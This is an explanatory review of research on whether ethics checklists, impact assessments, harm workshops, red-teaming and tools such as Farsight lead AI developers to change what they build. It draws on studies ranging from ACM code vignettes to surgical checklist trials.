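# Do impact assessments, ethics checklists, harm workshops and red-teaming change what AI developers build?

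## What these exercises are and what counts as changing a design

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems use several kinds of structured exercise to look for possible harms before they release a product. These anticipatory exercises include ethics checklists, impact assessments, harm workshops, red-teaming and safety tests that a system must pass before release. They differ widely in cost and in who takes part, but all rest on the premise that a team that foresees a harm can build something different. A design change is any change in what the company builds or releases, not just a completed form. It can be a change to the training data, the model, the features, the safeguards or the permitted uses, or to the decision to ship at all.

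A supermarket might want to add a meal assistant to its app that suggests recipes based on what customers say is left in the fridge. An ethics checklist is a list of questions or tasks that the team works through at set moments, such as whether anyone has tested the recipes for common allergens. An impact assessment is a longer written analysis of who the system may affect, how, and what the company will do about it. For the meal assistant, it would cover people with eating disorders, whom the team may never meet in its own testing. In a harm workshop, a facilitator leads the team in imagining how its product could hurt someone. An engineer may realise there that customers will type in things that are not food.

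In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail or behave harmfully so that developers can fix the faults. In this example, they would enter bleach as an ingredient and see whether the system returns a recipe. A release gate is a rule that the company may not release a system, or train it further, until the system meets a stated safety condition, such as producing no dangerous recipe in 10,000 test requests. Some AI developers have adopted related rules that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which are protocols for managing risks as models become more capable.

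Most of these ideas are older than the AI industry. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a written statement of effects for federal actions that significantly affect the environment, and the statement usually also sets out alternatives. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the thinking about impact statements to environmental law, and names human rights, privacy and data protection among the fields that adopted it. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed a version for public agencies that use automated decision systems, and likened it to environmental impact assessment. The US Congress set up an office for technology assessment in 1972 to tell legislators what effects new technologies might have. Under responsible innovation, which European research funders promoted in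 the 2010s, researchers should anticipate consequences while a project is still under way and change course in response. Red-teaming comes from military and security practice, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes it as an exercise in adversarial thinking that only later became a technical procedure.

### From a noticed harm to a reduced one

An exercise protects anyone only if five things happen: someone notices a harm, someone proposes a change, a person with authority over the product accepts the change, the team ships it, and the harm becomes rarer or milder than it would otherwise have been.

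Any of these steps can fail even if the others go well. Suppose the supermarket's team notices that the assistant may suggest peanuts to a customer with an allergy. The team's proposal may be too vague to build, such as "consider allergies". The product manager may turn down a good proposal because launch is two weeks away. An accepted change may be forgotten in a backlog. Or the team may ship a warning label that customers scroll past. The label is a mitigation, meaning a measure intended to make a harm less likely or less severe. In that case the exercise changed the design without making anyone safer.

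Up to the point of release, the arithmetic is a multiplication:

expected shipped changes = harms noticed × share proposed × share accepted × share shipped

Each share is a fraction of what remained after the previous step, and the formula assumes at most one change per harm. The formula stops at shipped changes because harm reduction has to be measured separately, for example in dangerous recipes per 10,000 requests. It also counts a reworded label and a cancelled launch as one change each, so the number of changes is a poor measure of their importance.

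The following numbers are invented. A workshop finds 20 possible harms in the meal assistant. Half of them lead to a proposal, the product manager accepts 40% of the proposals, and the team ships 75% of the accepted ones. The company then pays for a better workshop that finds twice as many harms.

| Invented case | Harms noticed | Changes proposed | Changes accepted | Changes shipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
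| Original workshop | 20 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Better workshop, shares stay the same | 40 | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| Better workshop, time for only four changes | 40 | 20 | 4 | 3 |

The middle row shows the result that a buyer of the better workshop hopes for. It depends on the accepted share staying at 40% when the number of proposals doubles, which there is often no reason to expect. If the engineers have time for only four changes before launch, the manager accepts four, the accepted share falls to 20%, and noticing more problems leads to no more shipped changes. When capacity is fixed, the number of shipped changes equals the share shipped times the smaller of the number of proposals and the capacity.

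A longer list might still let the manager pick four harms that are more serious, provided someone ranks them. A team with room for four changes but only two proposals would also gain from noticing more harms. To find out which step holds a given team back, a study has to measure more than the harms people noticed.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Even if the peanut warning ships, the workshop may not have caused it. The supermarket's lawyers might have demanded one anyway, or an ordinary tester might have found the fault a week later. To credit the workshop, we would need to know what the same team would have built without it, which nobody can observe.

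Comparing teams that held a harm workshop with teams that did not is a poor way to measure the workshop's effect, because teams choose whether to hold one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that voluntary adoption creates severe selection bias in observational studies of AI products. The same reasoning applies to workshops, since a team that signs up for one would probably have checked for harms anyway.

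The public record is also slanted, because firms have more reason to publish the faults they caught than the warnings they ignored. Meeting notes, rejected proposals and launch decisions would help correct the slant, but they mostly stay inside the firms. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that an assessment relies on expertise and information that only a project's creators have, which gives firms practical discretion over how they carry it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that risks are not necessarily low when a red team finds none, since testers with limited access or resources often miss faults.

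These difficulties suggest a rough ranking of the evidence, with randomised experiments first. Researchers assign teams by chance to the exercise or to a control group, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the exercise rather than to existing differences between the teams, as *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains in its glossary. Before-and-after comparisons come second, because something else that happened in the meantime, such as a new manager or a newspaper scandal, could have caused the change. A comparison group that went without the exercise over the same period helps account for such events.

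A documented case ranks third. Dated records can show that a finding led to a decision and then a release, but not how many other findings led to no change. Interviews can show why people acted, or why they think they did, but people misremember, hold back out of tact, and can be interviewed only if they are willing. Company statements rank last because the company decides what to include, though outsiders can check some of them, for example by seeing whether a promised safeguard exists.

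This order concerns only attribution, meaning how well a study can show that the exercise caused the change. Even a faultless experiment in which students list harms for an hour doesn't show how product managers would respond. A single well-documented case that follows a finding through to release can be more useful for learning whether these exercises change what ships.

### What a document is good for

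An assessment may be useful even if it doesn't change the product. If the meal assistant makes someone ill, investigators can use the written record to see who knew about the risk, who rejected the fix and why, so that someone has to answer for the decision.

*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* distinguishes two goals of impact assessments. The first is to make developers consider social impacts early, which Selbst expects to be difficult in the short term because firms want to avoid liability and make a profit. The second is to produce documentation that policymakers can learn from later, and this goal can be met without full compliance. Selbst also looks to "pause points" in development, when firms can pass information to regulators.

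Whether anyone is then held accountable depends on who can use the record. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) draws on environmental assessment to argue that the structure of accountability matters more than the required contents of the report. Under the 1969 US environmental law, people harmed by an agency's decision, including a decision to accept an assessment, can sue the agency. Without outside pressure of this kind, a company can drift into symbolic compliance, adopting the visible forms of a requirement while largely keeping its practices the same. Red-teaming may have the same problem. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a lack of consensus on its scope, structure and assessment criteria, and a concern that it is sometimes done more for show than to reduce risk.

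### How researchers have tested the tools

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) is relevant to how much of the published evidence goes beyond noticing harms. It examined how people evaluate "responsible AI tools", meaning aids for dealing with ethical issues in AI development. These include workshop guides and checklists, but also tools that are not anticipatory exercises, such as software for measuring bias.

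Between October and December 2022, the researchers collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research. They excluded 98: 35 were organisations, information services or conceptual proposals rather than tools, 35 were low-level mathematical methods that practitioners could not use directly, 17 were high-level principles, seven were unavailable or sold only under commercial licences, and four were unrelated to responsible AI. From the remaining 145, they picked 27 for variety and analysed 37 publications about them. Industry had made 15 of the 27. The selection included ten software toolkits, six documentation formats, five workshop guides and three aids for outside reviewers.

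Their analysis is based on three terms. Usability is how easily people can carry out an exercise. Efficacy is whether it produces the intended result under ideal test conditions. Effectiveness is whether using it in real work causes that result. A harm workshop could be easy to run (usable) and produce good safeguards in a trial with volunteers (efficacious), but still make no difference at a company three weeks from launch.

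Most of the evaluations tested usability, largely through small qualitative laboratory studies. Nine publications used workshops, seven used worked examples, and three reported the developers' own experience with the tool. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly. Two of them studied "initial effectiveness", one in a classroom and one across a series of pilot workshops. A third asserted that its workshop guide effectively supported exploring ethical considerations. The fourth merely observed that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

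Berman and colleagues accept that usability matters, since nobody adopts a tool they cannot work, but argue that judging tools by it can favour the wrong ones. Many of these tools exist to interrupt a team's habits, yet evaluators judged them by how smoothly they fitted into those habits. The test settings also left out much of the workplace. Evaluators often recruited through their own networks, inside one large firm or among computer science students, and set tasks on public datasets, one of them from the 1994 US census. They tended to watch one person use the tool alone, although teams build AI systems. In one study, evaluators told participants they would be their team's decision-maker, which removed the step where somebody else has to accept the change.

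Their remedy begins with a theory of change, a sequence of testable causal statements that link the use of a tool to its goal. For a dataset documentation form, the theory might be that if the people who make a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and developers read the record before choosing the dataset, then developers will train only on suitable data. A laboratory study of how well people fill in the form doesn't test whether developers read it before choosing. The five steps from noticing to harm reduction are also a theory of change. Testing the later steps is hard partly because, as the three authors admit, the field has no agreed measures of better development practice and no settled idea of what a control group would be.

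The researchers acknowledge three limits to their review. They chose the 27 tools for breadth, so four in 37 is not an estimate for all tools. They searched only in English, and companies may have run unpublished effectiveness studies.

### Whether the picture has changed

Later reviews show many more tools and more companies using them, but they do not show comparable growth in evidence that the tools change products.

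Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools and found some form of validation for 82 of them (36.3%). They counted validation of usability as well as effectiveness, and accepted a hypothetical case study or a test of the code as enough, so the share with evidence of effect in real work must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Of the validated tools, 78.0% addressed developers and 18.3% addressed organisational leaders, who often decide whether a proposed change goes ahead.

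The supply of tools has kept growing. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) counted 938 entries in the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, on 17 July 2025. They included 24 trust marks, which certify a system as trustworthy. These concentrate on testing and operation and give much less attention to planning and data collection. The paper points out that by the later stages, a flaw that entered with the data may be too costly to fix. In the formula, this lowers the share of changes that a manager will accept.

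The broadest update is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), which reviews 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, many participants had never heard of the tools researchers showed them. Since 2023, many report using such tools at work and adapting them. Research methods have changed less than adoption. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, while only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to build interventions and test them in the field, under the constraints companies actually face.

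Controlled comparisons tend to measure whether people identify harms, which is the easiest step to observe. In *AI LEGO* (2025), each participant used Google Docs and two versions of a purpose-built planning tool on prepared scenarios for early-stage AI products, and the researchers examined how the tools contributed to identifying harms. This is a stronger design than most interview studies use.

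The gap is widest for the newest systems. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues read are about predictive or traditional machine learning, and the team says future research should include developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This will be difficult because researchers still have little access to working practitioners.

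## Codes of ethics, reminders and checklists

The cheapest anticipatory exercise is to give developers something to read, such as a code of ethics, a one-line reminder or a list of questions. Researchers can easily give a text to some people at random and not to others, so codes and reminders are among the few exercises they have tested in controlled experiments.

### Telling developers to follow a code

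The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics that it describes as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code changes what developers say they would do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

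Everyone then answered the same 11 vignettes, which were short descriptions of a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer can copy company data to a personal drive and carry on working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 41 of the 49 who had seen the code chose to stay late, as did 47 of the 56 who had not (84% in both groups).

The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among students or professionals. To check whether students had skipped the code, they excluded those who neither opened the full text nor spent thirty seconds on the background page. This removed only two people and did not change the result.

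The samples were small, though, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the code. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code picked the first option, against 50% of those without it. This gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing each vignette separately, because running several tests makes a chance gap more likely. Even before such a correction, a study with about 50 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 27 percentage points or more. The control group had also read a sentence about ethics, which made an effect of the code harder to detect.

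A vignette study can show whether a text changes people's stated intentions, but not how they would act under pressure from a deadline and a manager. McNamara and colleagues had hoped to ask about real decisions, but their pilot interviewees struggled to recall any or were uncomfortable discussing them.

Another limit matters more for anticipatory exercises. The vignette lays out the dilemma and the options, so the participant only has to choose. If a code of ethics helps at all, it might be by making a developer realise that copying the data is an ethical question, and this design could not detect that effect.

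One side result suggests that knowing about a real scandal might work better than a code. Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions case, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and students who did not mention it were more willing to (p = 0.013). However, the study did not assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

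### A reminder, a guide and a better dataset

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, got closer to real development by having about 400 engineers each write a program to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details in a job application. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 people whose scores the researchers already had from an international survey of adult skills. About 80% of the engineers were attending a university machine learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework. The rest were freelancers, with almost four years' experience on average.

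The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not representative of those the program would be used on. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) specified in the trial's registration, titled *Biased Programmers?*, that the flaw worked against women. The second group received representative data. The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

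The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance and not by reducing bias. In statistics, bias is how far predictions miss the truth on average, in a consistent direction. Variance is how widely they scatter around their own average. The average squared error is the sum of the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that four engineers' programs each predict the score of the same woman, who in fact scores 70. The numbers below are invented.

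| Invented case | Four predictions | Average | Bias | Variance | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed data | 54, 58, 66, 70 | 62 | −8 | 40 | 104 |
| Flawed data and a reminder | 60, 61, 63, 64 | 62 | −8 | 2.5 | 66.5 |
| Representative data | 62, 66, 74, 78 | 70 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With the reminder, the engineers work more carefully and their programs' predictions vary less, so the squared error falls by more than a third. A company that tracked only accuracy would record a success, but the predictions for her are still eight points too low on average. She benefits a little, since the worst prediction is now 60 instead of 54, but the unfairness that the reminder was about remains. In the last row, the predictions vary as much as they did at first but are no longer too low on average.

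Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the guide is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the researchers could randomise who received the guide but not who understood it. Engineers who understand a guide to sampling correction are probably better at statistics to begin with.

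Better data helped the most. A third of its benefit was indirect, because engineers with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to rewards. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

They also found no evidence for the common assumption that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias write less biased programs. But two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes than a man's and a woman's, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair improved accuracy. Mixed teams may therefore help, even if no single member writes fairer code.

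The four-page summary of the experiment gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers cannot tell from it whether the reminder made much practical difference. Two of the same researchers later cited the experiment in a footnote as showing that simple reminders are among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. That claim is stronger than the original finding and hard to reconcile with an improvement that came mainly from lower variance.

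Even so, this experiment goes further than most research on anticipatory exercises, because it measured the programs that people built against the truth. No employer used the programs, so the experiment doesn't show a change in a shipped product or a reduction in harm. The largest gain came from more representative data, which an engineer reading a reminder often can't provide. Somebody has to pay for such data, and the reminder would need to reach that person.

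### When a manager drops the algorithm

A companion experiment, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020), surveyed US adults with management experience, about 500 in each of two studies. Participants read two business cases and recommended whether to adopt an algorithm, one for screening job applicants and one for small business loans. Each case ended with an uncomfortable fact, such as that 71% of the people the hiring software recommended for technical roles were men. The researchers based both cases on real studies in which the existing human process was even more unequal. They showed that comparison to a third of participants, let another third see it with an extra click, and didn't mention it to the rest.

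Before the second case in the first study, a random third of participants read an opinion piece arguing that AI cannot be fully rid of bias. Another third read one arguing that algorithms may still be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing. The first piece lowered recommendations to adopt by 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary), while the second raised them by 0.19. Readers of the first piece also thought lawsuits and bad publicity more likely.

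The paper slightly overstates its result when it describes managers as abandoning AI. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, participants who read the pessimistic piece did not differ significantly from those who read nothing. The clear difference on that question was between readers of the two opinion pieces. Seeing how the existing process performed had a bigger effect than either piece, raising recommendations by 0.65 standard deviations compared with not seeing it.

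Rejecting the algorithm is a design change, but not clearly a better design. In both cases the company would fall back on human decisions that were more unequal, so rejection made things worse by the measure that had worried the managers. There can be other good reasons to prefer human review, such as the chance to explain a decision or hear an appeal, but the researchers doubt that these explain the rejections. They point out that human judgements are harder to audit, so a firm may lower its risk of being sued without lowering the disparity.

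An anticipatory exercise that lists only the new product's harms is prone to this error. The supermarket that drops its meal assistant should ask what customers will use instead, which may be a general chatbot with no allergy warnings.

In the second study, some participants read an expert's report against the algorithm, written in plain words and attributed to a sociologist. Others read the same arguments with mathematical notation added and a physicist named as the expert. These changes lowered the yes-or-no recommendation by 0.21 standard deviations, which suggests that the way such an exercise is written up can affect its influence.

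### A checklist written with the people who would use it

A checklist ties questions to moments in a project, whereas a code or reminder leaves the reader to work out when to apply it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) observed that few AI ethics checklists appeared to have been designed with practitioners' help. Most consisted of yes-or-no questions, which make a difficult judgement look like simple compliance.

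The researchers, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a new checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, then held two rounds of workshops. In both rounds, participants used sticky notes to suggest changes to a draft and coloured dots to mark which items would be easy or hard for their team. In the second round, they also responded to storyboards showing good and bad ways a company might introduce the checklist.

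The resulting checklist covers six stages of a product, from first idea to maintenance after launch. At the first stage, the team describes the system's purpose and everyone it may affect, then looks for types of harm to each group, such as stereotyping or worse service. At the second, it does the same for the data it plans to collect. At the prototype stage, it tests with a range of users and breaks the results down by group, even if the system meets the team's fairness criteria, because those criteria may have missed something. The team then revises the system, and if it cannot fix a harm, it records why and considers stopping. Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, the published version, adds that looking at each demographic group separately may hide harms to people who belong to several.

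The researchers placed the checklist items at what surgeons call pause points, when a team already stops to review its work. For the supermarket's meal assistant, this would mean asking about people with allergies before anyone writes code, and again when the first test results come in.

The checklist deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, because participants feared that teams would game any number they had to reach. But a checklist made of prompts is almost impossible to fail. The completed form will look much the same whether a team "scrutinizes" its data for ten minutes or for a month.

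The practitioners worried most that a checklist would become a box-ticking exercise. One compared the idea to security checklists, which had led people to believe that their software was safe when it wasn't. Another suspected that highly procedural processes give people a procedural understanding of fairness. But many also described working without a checklist, which was hardly better. Fairness problems came to light by chance, when an engineer noticed one or when two colleagues met in a corridor. People who raised these problems risked becoming what one participant called the "annoying squeaky wheel", and some feared for their careers.

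The study's best argument for a checklist is that it can help people move from noticing a harm to proposing a change. If the process requires someone to ask about harm before launch, the person who asks is only doing their job. Participants wanted the equivalent of a big red button that anyone could press without becoming known as a troublemaker.

They also asked for worked examples and templates, room for each team to adapt the items, and visible support from senior managers. Some wanted the company to include fairness in how it evaluates teams, because teams short of time first drop work that isn't part of the official process. That request is in tension with the fear of gaming, since a team rated on fairness every quarter has a reason to appear fair even if its work isn't.

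Participants expected particular trouble with checklist items on consulting the people a system affects, for which they lacked money and methods, and on monitoring fairness after launch. Their teams usually tracked a released product's speed, revenue and adoption but not its fairness, even when they had tested for fairness beforehand. Without that monitoring, a company cannot tell whether a change it shipped reduced any harm.

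One participant's memory of a different checklist is the closest thing to evidence of an effect on releases. The participant recalled that when the company introduced accessibility checks for disabled users, teams at first would not delay a launch over them, but later did. The account doesn't separate the checklist's effect from that of other changes in those years, such as pressure from management or the law. Madaio and colleagues did not test their own checklist's effect on products, and left trials with working teams for later.

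### Checklists in firms since 2020

For a follow-up four years later, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the fairness checklist to their own products. Three had already used it. The study found that adapting a general checklist takes separate work, because somebody has to decide what an item means for a health algorithm or a translation system, persuade colleagues and settle who is responsible for the result. Employers gave little credit for this work, though the discussion involved may help a team agree on what it means by fairness.

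A team that skips this work may end up reusing a form that does not fit. One team described in the same paper had filled in a documentation template for one dataset, then reused it for another that seemed similar. The template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

The follow-up did not cover whether anyone's product had changed. Some designers of newer checklists claim less for them. The training course described in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a checklist only to help participants notice harms, by giving them a place to start when a project looks ethically complicated. Participants work through it in groups, with time for debate, because the course's designers accept that people may otherwise take a completed list as proof of compliance.

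### The surgical checklist

Medical researchers have tested whether a surgical checklist improves patient outcomes, and AI checklist designers often cite that checklist as a model. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the 19-item list for surgical teams to go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are technical, such as confirming that the patient has had antibiotics. Others get people talking, such as having everyone in the room give their name and role.

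In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted a surgical checklist. Deaths fell by almost half. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in a province that had made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. They compared the three months before each hospital adopted one with three months after, and found no significant improvement.

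| Study | Operations without / with checklist | Deaths without / with | Complications without / with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight hospitals (2009) | 3,733 / 3,955 | 1.5% / 0.8% | 11.0% / 7.0% |
| Ontario (2014) | 109,341 / 106,370 | 0.71% / 0.65% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

In Ontario, the odds of death were 9% lower after adoption, with a margin of uncertainty from 20% lower to 3% higher. That range is consistent with a small benefit but not with a halving, so too few patients can't be the whole explanation for the result.

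One explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the list. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape took this view in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), an editorial published alongside the study. The very high compliance figures came from the hospitals themselves, and if Leape is right, much of that compliance was symbolic. In the eight hospitals, by contrast, researchers worked with local teams to introduce the list and recorded what staff did. The share of patients who received all six basic safety measures rose from about a third to more than half.

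The other possibility is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at the same hospitals could have contributed. Staff also knew researchers were collecting data, and people tend to take more care when watched. Ontario's hospitals started from a much lower death rate, which left less to gain. The Ontario study also used administrative records, which can miss complications, and covered only the first few months, when teams may still have been learning.

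A randomised trial helps choose between these accounts. In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues had surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals start using the list in random order, and compared them with departments still waiting. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could have been due to chance. It seems likely, then, that the list can prevent harm when a hospital introduces it with care, but that requiring hospitals to report its use does not guarantee this. In Berman and colleagues' terms, there is good evidence of the list's efficacy, but its effectiveness depends on how a hospital adopts it.

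Similar problems arose in aviation. Checklists were already standard in cockpits when their misuse contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s, according to Madaio and colleagues. Pilots skipped items or ran them together because they thought other checks covered them. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures.

An AI team using a checklist has a harder task than a surgical team. When a nurse finds that a patient has not had antibiotics, everyone in the room knows the remedy, and the hospital will know within weeks whether the wound became infected. A product team that notices a possible harm may still have to invent the remedy, and may never know how many people it helped. Madaio and colleagues therefore consider structural engineering a closer parallel, because checklists there are used to confirm that the right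 people have met and discussed risks that nobody could list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

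## Tools that help developers notice and list possible harms

A team that uses a checklist to consider whom its product might hurt still has to think of the answers. Many developers have little practice at this. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts, the instructions for a language model. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts, and none of the other six said so. Several research groups have built tools that suggest possible harms or help people imagine them.

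### How Farsight works

Farsight is an add-on for software in which people write and test prompts. If a developer of the supermarket's meal assistant ran a prompt asking for recipes that use up leftovers, Farsight would compare it with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. For the comparison, a language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. The more reports resemble the prompt, the more alarming the symbol Farsight displays. Because the symbol depends on resemblance to past news, a product that could fail in a new way may raise no alarm.

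Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with headlines from the most similar reports and possible uses of the product. A language model generates these uses, each with one harm, and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. For the meal assistant, a high-stakes use might be a parent cooking for a child with an allergy.

Another click opens a diagram. The developer corrects a short summary of the product, and the model then lists, as branches, the product's uses, the people each use affects (the "stakeholders") and the harms they might suffer. The developer can delete branches, reword a branch and have the model regenerate what follows it, add harms that the model missed, and rate each harm's severity. The developer can then export everything as a text file. A light version of Farsight has the symbol and the sidebar but no diagram.

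### The experiment at Google

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 42 Google staff, half of them software engineers. They compared Farsight with an online guide they had put together from Microsoft's advice on modelling harms and an academic list of 20 types of harm. Participants listed possible harms of up to four products.

| Stage | Product | Help | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
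| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Classifier that flags toxic text | Farsight, light version or guide | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people only) | Maths tutor | A different tool from stage 2 | 25 minutes |

Participants were randomly assigned, as far as their schedules allowed, to six groups of seven. In the second stage, two groups used Farsight, two used the light version and two used the guide. Four groups went on to the fourth stage. One guide group switched to Farsight and the other to the light version, while one group from each Farsight version switched to the guide.

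The main result comes from comparing the two stages without help. After using Farsight, participants listed an average of 2.42 more harms than they had at first. After the light version they listed 3.00 more, and after the guide 0.14 fewer. The researchers also give the first two gains as Cohen's d, a measure of effect size:

Cohen's d = difference between averages ÷ standard deviation

With Farsight, the average gain of 2.42 harms was 1.21 times the standard deviation of participants' results (d = 1.21), which implies a standard deviation of two harms. For the light version, d was 1.27. Researchers commonly call any d above 0.8 large, but d only compares the gain with the spread in results and doesn't show whether two more harms on a list are worth having for a company.

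The researchers tested whether each gain differed from zero, not whether it differed from the guide's result, but with 14 people per tool and a spread of about two harms, a gap of more than 2.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. Tiredness may explain some of the gap, since the researchers suspect that the demanding guide left three participants with less energy for the next list. They also ran the unaided test straight after the tool, so nobody knows whether the gain lasts. Although the paper describes the full version as more effective than the light one on all measures, the light version did slightly better on this one.

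People ended up with about four more harms when using either version of Farsight than when using the guide. This is weaker evidence that they got better at noticing harms, because the language model had written many of the harms and participants only had to pick those they agreed with.

### Whether the extra harms were any good

Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms without knowing which tool the participant had used. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Neither average likelihood nor average severity changed significantly after participants used any of the tools.

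The raters hardly agreed with one another, though. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Raters agreed only slightly more than chance on how likely or severe the harms were. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, even on a version that gives partial credit for near misses. If two raters would agree on half the harms by chance, a kappa of 0.14 means that they agree on 57%. When one participant suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, three raters scored the likelihood 1, 4 and 3.

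Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the listed harms stayed the same. Their data show only that they detected no change, because the ratings were so noisy that the study could easily have missed a real rise or fall.

Recordings of participants thinking aloud show more clearly what improved. At first, most participants started from technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary. Afterwards, more of them started from who would use the product and for what. Farsight did the most to make them consider people who never use the product and harms that lead to further harms. The guide also changed how people thought, although their lists of harms didn't get longer, and several of its users began to pay more attention to under-represented groups.

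### What participants would do about the harms

Farsight did not suggest remedies, but many participants volunteered some. For the toxicity classifier, two wanted to let people appeal if it got their posts removed, and two others wanted a human to review removals. Two suggested collecting more varied examples of toxic text to improve the prompt. Another would add instructions to guard against biased output and data leaks, and would reconsider whether to continue with the feature.

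These are proposed changes, which are the second of the five steps from noticing a harm to reducing it. The classifier was an exercise, so nobody had to build the appeals process or pay for the reviewers.

Three other participants complained that the tool gave them nothing to act on. One felt scared and overwhelmed by the number of harms, and another said of possible misuse, "I feel like I can't do much about it." A third worried that people have an "empathy quota", and that a long list might use it up at the expense of more useful work. Wang and colleagues compare this to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff learn to ignore alarms that don't call for action. After the study, they added links to safety resources in the exported file.

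### Datasheets and generated examples

Developers can also miss a harm because they know too little about their data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that the makers of a dataset write a datasheet explaining, among other things, why and how they collected the data, what it contains and what it is suitable for. This was partly to help developers choose suitable data and avoid unwanted bias. Developers still have to infer possible harms from the datasheet, whereas Farsight suggests harms directly.

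Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether reading a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical issues. Engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition, some with a datasheet describing the data and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often. They also relied on it heavily to work out what an issue involved, which Boyd treats as a separate skill from noticing it.

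However, the engineers received a finished datasheet as part of the task. In a company, someone has to write it and the developer has to open it. Boyd later designed a digital guide that helps engineers find a suitable technical tool for an ethical concern, which is help that Farsight's users lacked.

Farsight builds on AHA!, a 2023 framework for anticipating the harms of classifiers. AHA! generates short fictional situations involving people whom a classifier might affect, and crowd workers and a language model supply examples of harm. According to Wang and colleagues, its creators evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether specialists find the examples useful, but not what a product team would do with them.

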